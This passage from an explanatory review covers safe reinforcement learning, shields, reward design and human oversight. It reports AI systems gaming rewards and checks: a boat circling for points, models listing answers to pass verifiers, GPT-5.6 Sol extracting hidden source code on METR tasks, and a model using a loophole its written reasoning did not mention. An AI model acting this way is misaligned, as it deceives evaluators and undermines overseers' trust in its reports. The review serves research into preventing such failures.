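Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data added little. The remaining collisions were also less severe. For the policy trained by self-play alone, 23.3% of collisions involved a change of speed above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises sharply, compared with 2.0% for the anchored policy in that analysis. However, the policy with the 30-minute anchor left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. The recorded drivers could not react to the car under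 test, so the figures are only a proxy for driving among people.

These results support part of the argument for learning from experience. Imitation did worse than self-play with an anchor even though it used about 2,500 times as much human data, and the anchored policies far outperformed the imitators that anchored them, so human examples need not limit how well an agent performs. But experience alone did not produce the best driver. Gigaflow's developers added a detailed reward, and Cornelisse and colleagues added half an hour of recordings, both of which gave the agent information about how people drive.

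Two newer papers extend self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the lack of camera input by using a Gigaflow policy to teach one that works from images. The student practises in traffic and learns what the teacher would have done in each situation it reaches. On the HUGSIM benchmark, the student scored 14.6 points higher than a policy trained by plain imitation. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own physics, rewards and goals. It still uses no recorded human journeys, but it requires more human design work because people have to choose the rewards and goals for each type of road user.

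### Language models and automatic checks

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, extended the case for learning from experience alone to language models. In this phase of training, its developers used no human ratings or worked examples of good reasoning, relying instead on verifiable rewards, which an automatic check computes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the two kinds they combined. An accuracy reward compares the final answer with the known one or runs the model's code, and a format reward checks that the model has placed its reasoning between the required markers.

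The algorithm has the model write a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25. The right answers are then 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek reports that the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a demanding American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, though it was not shown how to do either in this phase.

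Unlike AlphaGo Zero, whose network started from random weights, R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model already trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. *RLVER* (2025) explains that "Zero" refers only to the absence of further supervised training before reinforcement learning begins. The base model must already succeed sometimes, because if all eight answers are wrong, they get the same accuracy score and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Researchers still disagree about whether this training adds abilities or mostly makes the model better at using those it has.

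People also supplied the questions, the correct answers, the checks and a template telling the model to reason before it answers. R1-Zero is good evidence that a model can learn to reason without step-by-step human guidance, but weak evidence that it could learn to reason without human knowledge. The method also needs answers that a program can check. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) observes that such work has concentrated on mathematics and coding, where these checks are easy to find, and even there the checks can have flaws.

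*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that the model's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed several languages. Rewarding correct answers does not train a model to write clearly. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek brought back supervised examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. A later stage added rewards from a model of people's preferences about helpfulness and safety. Silver and Sutton's worry about interpretability had therefore already come true in a mild form, and DeepSeek responded with more human guidance.

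None of these agents needed a person to approve its actions while it learned, which counts against any general claim that people must guide training. But they all practised in settings where mistakes had minor consequences and a program could compute the score. A policy used outside such a setting may still do harm, and the second opposing position is about how to prevent that.

### Putting a limit in the objective

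The policies in the driving experiments choose an action several times a second, too often for a person to approve each one, and a person who watches for hours will sometimes look away. A program can check every action in the same way at any hour. It also needs no explanation of the policy, because it checks only the action.

The simplest automatic protection is a penalty in the reward, but an agent may still cause harm if it gains more reward than the penalty takes away. In the Tartu simulator, each driver had its own penalty for collisions, drawn at random between almost nothing and 1. Pairs in which both drivers had penalties below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but accounted for 8% of the collisions, because these drivers had correctly learned that crashing reduced their reward very little.

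Suppose the forestry robot has three ways of recording a rare tree, and that failure means tipping over:

| Action | Value | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cut across the soft ground | 10 | 5% |
| Follow the track | 8 | 0.5% |
| Photograph it from a distance | 3 | 0% |

With no penalty, the robot cuts across the soft ground. If tipping over costs *P* points, crossing the soft ground is worth 10 − 0.05*P*, taking the track is worth 8 − 0.005*P*, and staying put is worth 3. The robot therefore takes the track only when *P* is between about 44 and 1,000. Below that range it crosses the soft ground, and above it the robot stays put. The range is wide in this example, but a developer who has to choose *P* before training does not know where it lies.

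Constrained reinforcement learning lets the developer state the acceptable amount of harm directly. The agent receives a reward *r* and a separate cost *c* at each step, and it has to find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c_t\right] \le d$$

The first sum is the ordinary objective. The second is the agent's expected total cost, and *d* is the most that the developer will accept. If *c* is 1 when the robot tips over and 0 otherwise, then for a single decision a *d* of 0.01 limits the risk of tipping over to 1%. A common way to solve the problem is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a weight λ (lambda) that changes during training. The algorithm raises λ while the expected cost is above *d* and lowers it when the cost is below, so the developer doesn't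 have to guess the right penalty.

Because the limit applies to an average, the robot's best policy under a 1% limit is to cut across the soft ground one time in nine and take the track the other eight. Compared with always taking the track, this raises its average value from 8 to about 8.2 and brings its average risk to exactly 1%, but the robot still takes a 5% risk each time it crosses the soft ground. The usual algorithms also have to estimate the risk from experience, so the agent may break the limit many times before it learns to stay within it. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it is a poor way to protect someone standing next to the machine.

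### How a shield works

A shield is a program that blocks actions that would break a stated safety rule. It applies to each action rather than to an average, and it can protect the agent during training as well as in use. The program that stopped Abel and colleagues' agents from breaking a speed limit was a very simple shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) made the idea more general, using methods engineers developed to prove that hardware and software meet their specifications.

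Someone writes a rule for what must never happen, in a form that a program can check. For the forestry robot, the rule might be never to reach the edge of a patch of soft ground.

The shield needs a model of how actions change the situation, but the model only has to cover what affects the rule. Here it can leave out the trees and the camera and track only the robot's speed and its distance from the edge. Suppose that each second the robot can raise its speed by 1 metre per second, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, and that it then travels at the new speed for that second. Its top speed is 3 metres per second.

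The program finds the safe actions by working backwards from the forbidden states. A robot that is 1 metre from the edge at speed 3 is still on firm ground, but even if it brakes, it will travel 2 metres in the next second. The program therefore marks this state as unsafe too. It then marks every state from which no action avoids the unsafe states, and repeats this until it finds no more. An action is safe if it keeps the robot out of all the unsafe states.

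Suppose the robot is 4 metres from the edge at speed 2. Accelerating would put it 1 metre away at speed 3, which is a marked state, so the shield blocks that action. Holding its speed is allowed and brings it to 2 metres, where the shield allows only braking. The robot then stops 1 metre from the edge. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or check the action the agent chooses and replace it with a safe one if necessary.

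The shield intervened while the robot was still 4 metres from danger. It works backwards from the danger to avoid the late reaction that Abel and colleagues feared from a human supervisor.

Often no useful action is completely safe. A probabilistic shield then calculates the chance that each action will lead to a failure and blocks any action whose chance is above a limit. With a limit of 1%, it blocks the route across the soft ground, which has a risk of 5%, and permits the other two. The agent takes the track, which is worth 8, because it is the more valuable of the two. It cannot cross the soft ground one time in nine, as it could under the constrained objective.

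The developer still has to decide what the 1% applies to. If it applies to each decision, a robot that takes a 0.5% risk 200 times has about a 63% chance of tipping over at least once. To limit the risk for a whole day, the shield has to predict that far ahead, which requires more computation and a more accurate model.

### What the guarantee covers

A shield's guarantee is proved only for its model of the environment. If the model gives the track a risk of 0.5% but rain has raised the true figure to 5%, the shield will let the robot through every time, even though a forester who saw the mud would not. Alshiekh and colleagues tried their method on simulated tasks such as a water tank and the game Pac-Man, where the designer can write an exact model, unlike in forests and streets.

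Larger problems also force the designer to simplify. A model that records 100 positions and 10 speeds for one vehicle has 1,000 states. If it describes five other vehicles in the same detail, it has 10¹⁸, far too many to check one by one. The designer must then leave something out or make assumptions about what other people will do. If the designer assumes that a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment, the shield might never let a car pass a busy pavement, but the assumption that pedestrians will behave as usual will sometimes be wrong.

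The rule can fail even when the model is accurate. In the Tartu simulator, the penalty for running a red light applied when a car crossed the red stop line, and the line covered only the lane that entered the junction. In 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. This was reward hacking, or collecting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. A shield that enforced the same rule on the same map would have allowed the manoeuvre, because the car never crossed the red line. The researchers found the loophole by watching recordings, and they suggest also penalising cars that drive through the junction on red. They don't yet have a general method for deciding whether a car has given way at a stop line, so nobody could write that rule into a shield either.

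A shield also does not ensure that the agent does its job. A robot with the mistyped reward of 7 for the common tree would photograph that tree safely but never set off.

People remain responsible for a shielded agent, but much of their work moves to an earlier stage. They write the rule, check the model against the real surroundings and revise both when conditions change. They need to understand the shield rather than the policy, and a rule about soft ground is much easier to read than a neural network. This is an advantage over human supervision wherever the danger is known in advance and sensors can detect it. A shield gives no protection against a danger that nobody thought to include in the rule, such as a tree that a forestry crew is about to fell across the track.

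## Development: whether a reward can be written without continuing human correction

A shield enforces only the rule that someone wrote, and an agent likewise learns from the reward as written, even if its author meant something else. Developers can seldom measure exactly what they want. A passenger wants a drive that is quick, safe, comfortable and considerate, while a developer can measure speed, collisions and distance from the centre of the lane. The reward is therefore a proxy for the goal. The two usually agree on ordinary behaviour, or the developer would have picked a different proxy. But training searches for whatever scores highest, and it may find behaviour that the developer never considered and that scores well without achieving the goal.

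OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which an agent learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. More training would not have fixed this, because circling earned more points than racing.

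### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Let *J*(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect, measured either by the proxy or by the true reward, which captures what people actually want. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

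In other words, a change from π to π′ would raise the score and make the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the written reward counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, though its work is worth 2 to the owner. Switching to cleaning only the attic raises its score to 1 but lowers the value of its work to 1.

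If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom and leaves out only the kitchen, no such switch exists among policies that always clean the same rooms. Any change that raises the score adds at least one room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. This no longer holds if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten. Switching from the second robot to the first raises the score from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the owner's reward from 1.9 to 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total.

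The theorem shows only that some change in policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never find that change. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of reward hacking is strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. Under this definition, a proxy with small faults is acceptable as long as training on it leaves people better off than before.

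### How designers go wrong

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten gave enough detail to compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed a higher total.

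They then worked out how often a car could crash before driving became no better than staying parked. If a share *p* of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the break-even point is where

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

and *G* is the total reward for a journey. Suppose a successful trip of 10 km earns 100 points, a crash comes to −50 and parking earns 0. Then *p* is one-third, so the reward would rate driving as highly as parking even if the car crashed on two trips out of three, or once every 10 km. To demand the American average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, the reward would have to charge about 8.3 million points for a crash.

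Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, based on the researchers' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where the comparison is unfair. Too large a penalty can keep a car parked, just as it kept the forestry robot from moving, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

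Thirteen of the 19 publications also used reward shaping to hint at how the car should drive, for instance by penalising lane changes. That penalty discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. A safe way to give hints, which DeepMind (2020) mentions in connection with the boat, is to make the extra reward "potential-based". The developer assigns every state a number, rewards the agent when a move raises that number and penalises it when a move lowers it. If the number is the boat's progress along the course, a full circle adds no net reward, leaving discounting aside, because the boat loses on the return whatever it gained on the way out. None of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely came with this kind of guarantee.

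Those rewards no longer show how well an agent can drive, since Gigaflow's policy did far better in 2025. The way rewards are designed has changed less. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had set some weights, watched what the agent learned and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate a driving reward apart from a list of eight manual checks. It calls at least one of them, whether the reward accidentally encourages bad behaviour, impractical to do by hand for something as complex as driving.

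For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent becomes hungry whenever it stops eating, becomes thirsty at random and cannot eat while thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. Each participant chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

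Just over half (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant chose these values:

| State | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The values look reasonable, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever. The agent earns 0.3 a step there, while a trip to the food risks a long walk back at −1 a step. Like this participant, most (83%) rated how good each state was without considering how the rewards would add up over time.

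A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct by definition, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of participants shaped the reward. Their mistakes therefore reflect a habit of embellishing rewards more than the lack of a correct one.

Participants also fitted their rewards too closely to one algorithm. Booth and colleagues examined 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate computer experiment, the same reward led to a true score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another. When the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did with them, changing the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking.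 These results come from a single toy task, but they suggest that developers should recheck a reward after changing the algorithm or its settings.

A reward can also stop working because the agent becomes more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents of different strengths, mostly by varying network size. Under five of the nine rewards, stronger agents did worse on the true objective, and for four of those the decline came suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

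In one traffic task, the agent controls cars joining a highway, and the reward is the average speed of all vehicles instead of the average journey time. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the other traffic a little, but larger ones stop the car on the ramp. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one more joining would slow everyone to 25. If it joins, the average speed is 25. If it stops, the average is 300 divided by 11, or about 27. Stopping therefore earns a higher reward, even though the passengers in the stopped car make no progress.

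Most of the flawed rewards were strongly correlated with the true ones, so a developer who checked them on ordinary behaviour would have seen little wrong. Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compared each new policy with a smaller, trusted one. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers built these rewards to be flawed, so five in nine does not estimate how often real rewards fail. One of the "true" rewards is also debatable. In the insulin task, the true reward was based on the cost of treatment to the patient, and the larger networks did worse on it because they gave more insulin, which reduced the medical risk. Many doctors would not call that a failure. The traffic result is harder to dismiss, and it means that a reward that was safe for an older agent may need to be checked again for a newer one.

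### Learning the reward from people's choices

If nobody can write a good reward, a program can try to infer one from what people prefer, as in the training of ChatGPT. The steps are:

1. The agent produces two examples of behaviour, A and B. For a language model, these are two replies to the same request.
2. A person, the rater, picks the better one.
3. A neural network called the reward model gives each example a score, *R*(A) and *R*(B). A formula turns the two scores into the probability that a rater would pick A.
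4. Training adjusts the network so that the choices raters actually made become more probable.
5. The agent trains on the network's scores as it would on a written reward.

The formula in the third step is

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,R(B) - R(A)}}$$

Suppose a forester compares two of the forestry robot's routes, and the reward model scores them 3 and 2. The model then predicts a 73% chance that the forester will pick the first route, because 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁽³⁻²⁾) is about 0.73. If the forester picks the second, training narrows the gap between the scores or reverses it.

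Only the difference between the scores matters, so 103 and 102 would also give 73%. The figure also doesn't show whether foresters disagree with each other. Every forester could pick the first route about three times in four, or 73% of foresters could always pick it and the rest never. Either way, the reward model gives the first route the higher score, and an agent trained on it will act on the majority's view.

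Careless mistakes by raters do limited damage. If one route deserves 2 points more than another, the formula gives it an 88% chance of winning. If raters press the wrong button one time in ten, the better route wins about 80% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.4 instead of 2. The order is still right, and more comparisons will make the estimate more precise. A shared bias is much worse. If all raters favour long replies enough to add 3 points to them, a long reply that deserves 2 points less than a short one will score higher, and collecting more comparisons will not correct the error.

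The agent can make this worse. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) points out that a system learning from human feedback can influence that feedback, for example by producing answers that are hard for people to judge. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed itself between the object and the camera, so the reward model wrongly rewarded it.

Even unbiased raters leave gaps in the learned reward, because they see only a sample of what the agent might do, while training searches the rest. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is bad but, by a quirk of the reward model, gets the top score. Someone who reads one random reply has a 0.1% chance of seeing a bad one. A procedure that generates 1,000 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of choosing a bad one. This is over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while quality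 falls.

Pan and colleagues list early examples. An agent trained on a learned reward for Pong hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point, and a language model trained too hard on learned scores wrote summaries that people considered worse. In several Atari games, agents trained against a reward model that no longer received new human judgements reached high predicted scores but low real ones. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) show mathematically in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model can have a low error on its training data and still produce a very poor policy, mainly because training the policy changes which situations arise. A low enough error does guarantee against this, but a developer who measures the error on old data may not know how low is enough.

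One remedy is to keep asking people to compare the agent's latest behaviour, so that the data include the new faults. Another is to penalise the agent for moving far from its starting policy, much as Cornelisse and colleagues anchored their drivers to human recordings, though this also limits how much the agent can improve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) combines a written reward with human feedback that corrects it. Under the assumptions of its main theorem, the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as a chosen reference policy. All three remedies rely on people or their past behaviour, but the first requires people to make new comparisons for as long as training continues.

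### Rewards that a program can check

Verifiable rewards, like those used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, could remove the need for continuing human correction because they don't rely on raters, who might tire or share a bias. However, the programs that compute these rewards check only what someone has specified.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles whose solution is a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tests whether the proposed rule sorts the given trains correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often gave up looking for a rule and listed each train's direction. Such a list passes the check but can't be used to classify a new train. Helff and colleagues did not find this shortcut in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models without such training. Those models differ from GPT-5 in many other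 ways, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that the training causes the shortcut. A stricter checker could rename the trains before testing the answer, so that a list would fail while a real rule would still pass.

Automatic checks on whether a model has followed instructions have a similar weakness. A program can count how often a required word appears in a reply, but it can't determine whether the reply is useful. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that earlier researchers addressed this by adding a second score, either from a reward model trained on human preferences or from another language model that judges whether the reply meets the request. Using a reward model brings back the human judgements that the automatic check was meant to replace.

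Programming tasks are well suited to automatic checks because a computer can run the code, but the tests sit inside a larger environment of files and tools, any part of which may give the answer away. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers inspected their training environments before the training run, yet still merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during it. One environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback. Another kept the correct repair in the project's version history, where the agent could look it up. Some tasks had no problem statement. The developers write that the "real test" of the environments came during training, when increasingly capable agents were trying to maximise reward.

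Other audits also find many faults. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites one in which AI agents attacked 1,968 command-line tasks and found ways to cheat on 323 of them, about 16%. It is less clear whether such faults spoil training. The same paper cites a preregistered experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests made a difference of only 0.20 percentage points on new problems. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two conflicting accounts in the research. In one, training still works when the checker is wrong up to 20% of the time, and any cheating comes from the model's earlier training. In the other, training amplifies a small tendency to cheat.

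The disagreement may come partly from differences in the kind of error, as it does with human raters. Random errors favour no particular behaviour, so they mostly slow learning down. But if a checker always accepts the same wrong answer, the model learns to give that answer. The second account includes evidence that such systematic errors can delay progress, halt it or make performance collapse. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this on a task where the researchers could compute the exact reward and introduce seven known kinds of error into the checker. Training with one lenient checker lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and a different lenient checker did more damage. The study used small models, with 4 billion parameters, and one training method on one kind of task.

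Developers can find some faults in a reward before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many odd inputs to see where it fails. Fuzzing can expose a checker that runs only the tests the model can see, or one that accepts a printed claim of success as proof. It can automate much of the search, but someone still has to decide whether an unexpected answer that passes is a cheat or a clever solution.

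This decision can change a result enormously. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

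| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement and notes that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The result comes from an evaluation, so it doesn't show which rewards OpenAI used in training. But if a developer trained a model on the same tasks and trusted the automatic score, training would reward cheating and make it more common.

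The harm may extend beyond the task. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to cheat in Anthropic's programming environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders lacked the models and environments needed to repeat the experiment exactly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models.

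Golechha and colleagues trained four models on programming tasks with three deliberate loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models still learned to use them under most training settings, because doing so earned reward. In another version, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented documents that mentioned the loopholes, and the later instructions did not mention them. Two of the four models then learned to cheat. Across four runs with those two models, between 5.7% and 12.8% of responses in later tests were misaligned, and most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague. Golechha and colleagues conclude that cheating appeared consistently but wider misbehaviour did not. Anthropic's result therefore seems to show a real risk, whose size depends on the model and the training, and to give developers a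 reason to fix a known loophole even when the cheating itself looks harmless.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help developers find loopholes. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's reasoning, and METR welcomed the company's policy of not training against it, since a model penalised for writing about cheating may learn to hide its intentions. But written reasoning is not always a faithful explanation of what the model does. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, the larger Olmo model worked on the problem honestly in its reasoning, then used the loophole, which it had not mentioned.

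### Which rewards can be left alone

A developer can leave a reward unchanged if it measures the goal itself, a program computes it exactly, and the agent cannot tamper with that program or look up its answers. The result of a Go game meets these conditions, as does the count of steps without hunger in Booth and colleagues' grid experiment. A proof checker's result nearly meets them, although a mathematician should confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning. For such rewards, one careful inspection before training may be enough, and the grid experiment suggests that further adjustment can do more harm than good.

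Software tests need continuing human correction more often than it seems. They usually cover only part of the goal, and the agent works in the same environment that holds them. *Avalon-M1*'s developers had to keep repairing their tests during training, and a more capable agent would probably have exposed more flaws. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, ranks checks that run code or a physical experiment above checks by another model. It cites evidence that agreement with the truth drops sharply when a reward can't be checked mechanically.

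People need to keep revising a reward when the goal depends on what other people want or will tolerate, as in driving and conversation. A written driving reward needs another check when the agent gets stronger, the algorithm changes or the car moves to a city with different driving habits. A reward model needs new comparisons whenever training takes the agent beyond the behaviour that raters have seen. This work takes much less time than approving every action, and much of it requires no explanation of the policy. Knox and colleagues added up the points for two journeys and found that seven rewards favoured a crash, without having to examine a trained network.

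## Learning: what human intervention buys and what it costs

Nobody could approve every action in a training run of 100 million steps, but a person might do so for the first few hours and then hand the job to a program. Abel and colleagues proposed this arrangement in 2017, but used a short program in place of the person in their tests. Later that year, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested it with people. The goal was for the agent to learn without a single catastrophe, meaning an action that the overseer would never accept, even from a beginner. A learner driver, for example, may drive very slowly but must not hit a pedestrian.

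### Blocking the worst actions

The scheme has three phases:

1. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down game and sees each action before it takes effect. If the action is catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.
2. The computer stores every situation and action, with a label that records whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these labels to imitate the person.
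3. Once the Blocker does well on examples held back from its training, the person retires. The Blocker takes over for good, and the game runs at full speed.

A single missed catastrophe defeats the purpose of the scheme, while blocking a harmless move only slows learning. The researchers can therefore start the Blocker with a threshold so low that it blocks too much, then raise the threshold until the agent can learn the game. The Blocker does the same job as a shield, but nobody can prove that it works because it is not based on a written rule.

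Nothing an agent does in an Atari game causes real harm, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain events to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. A last-moment correction can prevent all of these, so the overseers didn't need to be skilled at the games. Two of the researchers oversaw the agents for about 4.5 hours. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

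With the scheme in place, agents learned to play Pong and Space Invaders well and caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths in a million frames.

Road Runner was harder partly because an agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker presumably failed because that corner looked unlike the examples it had learned from.

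Reward models have the same weakness, since an agent in training finds whatever the network misjudges. Saunders and colleagues worked out what had happened by watching videos of the agent, long after human oversight was supposed to have ended. They then went back through the 20,000 frames they had labelled, spent 20 minutes correcting their mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The death rate fell by a factor of 20.

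### Why penalties alone failed

Saunders and colleagues also tested a simpler scheme that drops the blocking after the supervised phase and relies on the penalty alone. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty for a catastrophe larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

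Some of these catastrophes were the ordinary cost of trial and error, but the Pong agent kept attempting them after it had mastered the game. To find out why, the researchers counted attempts per game while the Blocker was still in place, with and without further learning, and with and without randomness in the choice of action:

| | Random choice among likely actions | Always the most likely action |
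|---|---|---|
| Learning continues | 0.012 | 0.079 |
| Learning stops | 0.003 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the agent kept learning, but stopping the learning did. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a neural network learned earlier. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen no longer gets examples of what happens there, but its weights keep changing for other reasons. The probability of the forbidden move should have stayed near one in a billion, but it sometimes rose as high as 0.3. If nobody blocks the agent, it then makes the move, receives the penalty and learns again to avoid the move.

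These learning algorithms date from 2017, and later ones may forget less, but the result is still a reason to be wary of letting a policy keep learning after release.

### The hours of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time, *C*, with a simple formula:

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t* is the time the person spends on each observation, *N* is the number of example catastrophes the Blocker needs, and ρ (rho) is the number of observations the person reviews per catastrophe. In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *N* was 120 and ρ was 166, which comes to about 4.4 hours of the person's time.

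ρ grows as the agent improves, so a careful agent takes much more human time to supervise in this way than a reckless one. A beginner tries the forbidden move often, but after 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

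Dangers that appear late in a game increase the time a human must spend watching. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off a ledge, and agents of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that have ledges. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a human would have to watch for a year or more. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, the watching would take two and a half years. They conclude that their version of the scheme would not scale even to other Atari games.

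One period of human oversight can at least serve several agents. The Pong Blocker prevented every catastrophe when used with agents of other designs, including one that the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. The researchers also suggest calling the overseer only when the agent enters an unfamiliar situation, but the program that decides when to call would have to recognize every new danger.

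### Taking over in order to teach

With a physical robot, a person may also step in because the robot might otherwise never succeed. A robot arm in a laboratory may have only an afternoon to find good behaviour by chance, whereas Gigaflow's driving policy had thousands of simulated years.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that later teams use as a baseline. An operator first steers the arm with a hand controller to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns from these examples to judge from camera images whether the task is finished. It then gives the robot a positive reward for finishing the task and nothing otherwise. The operator also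 records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

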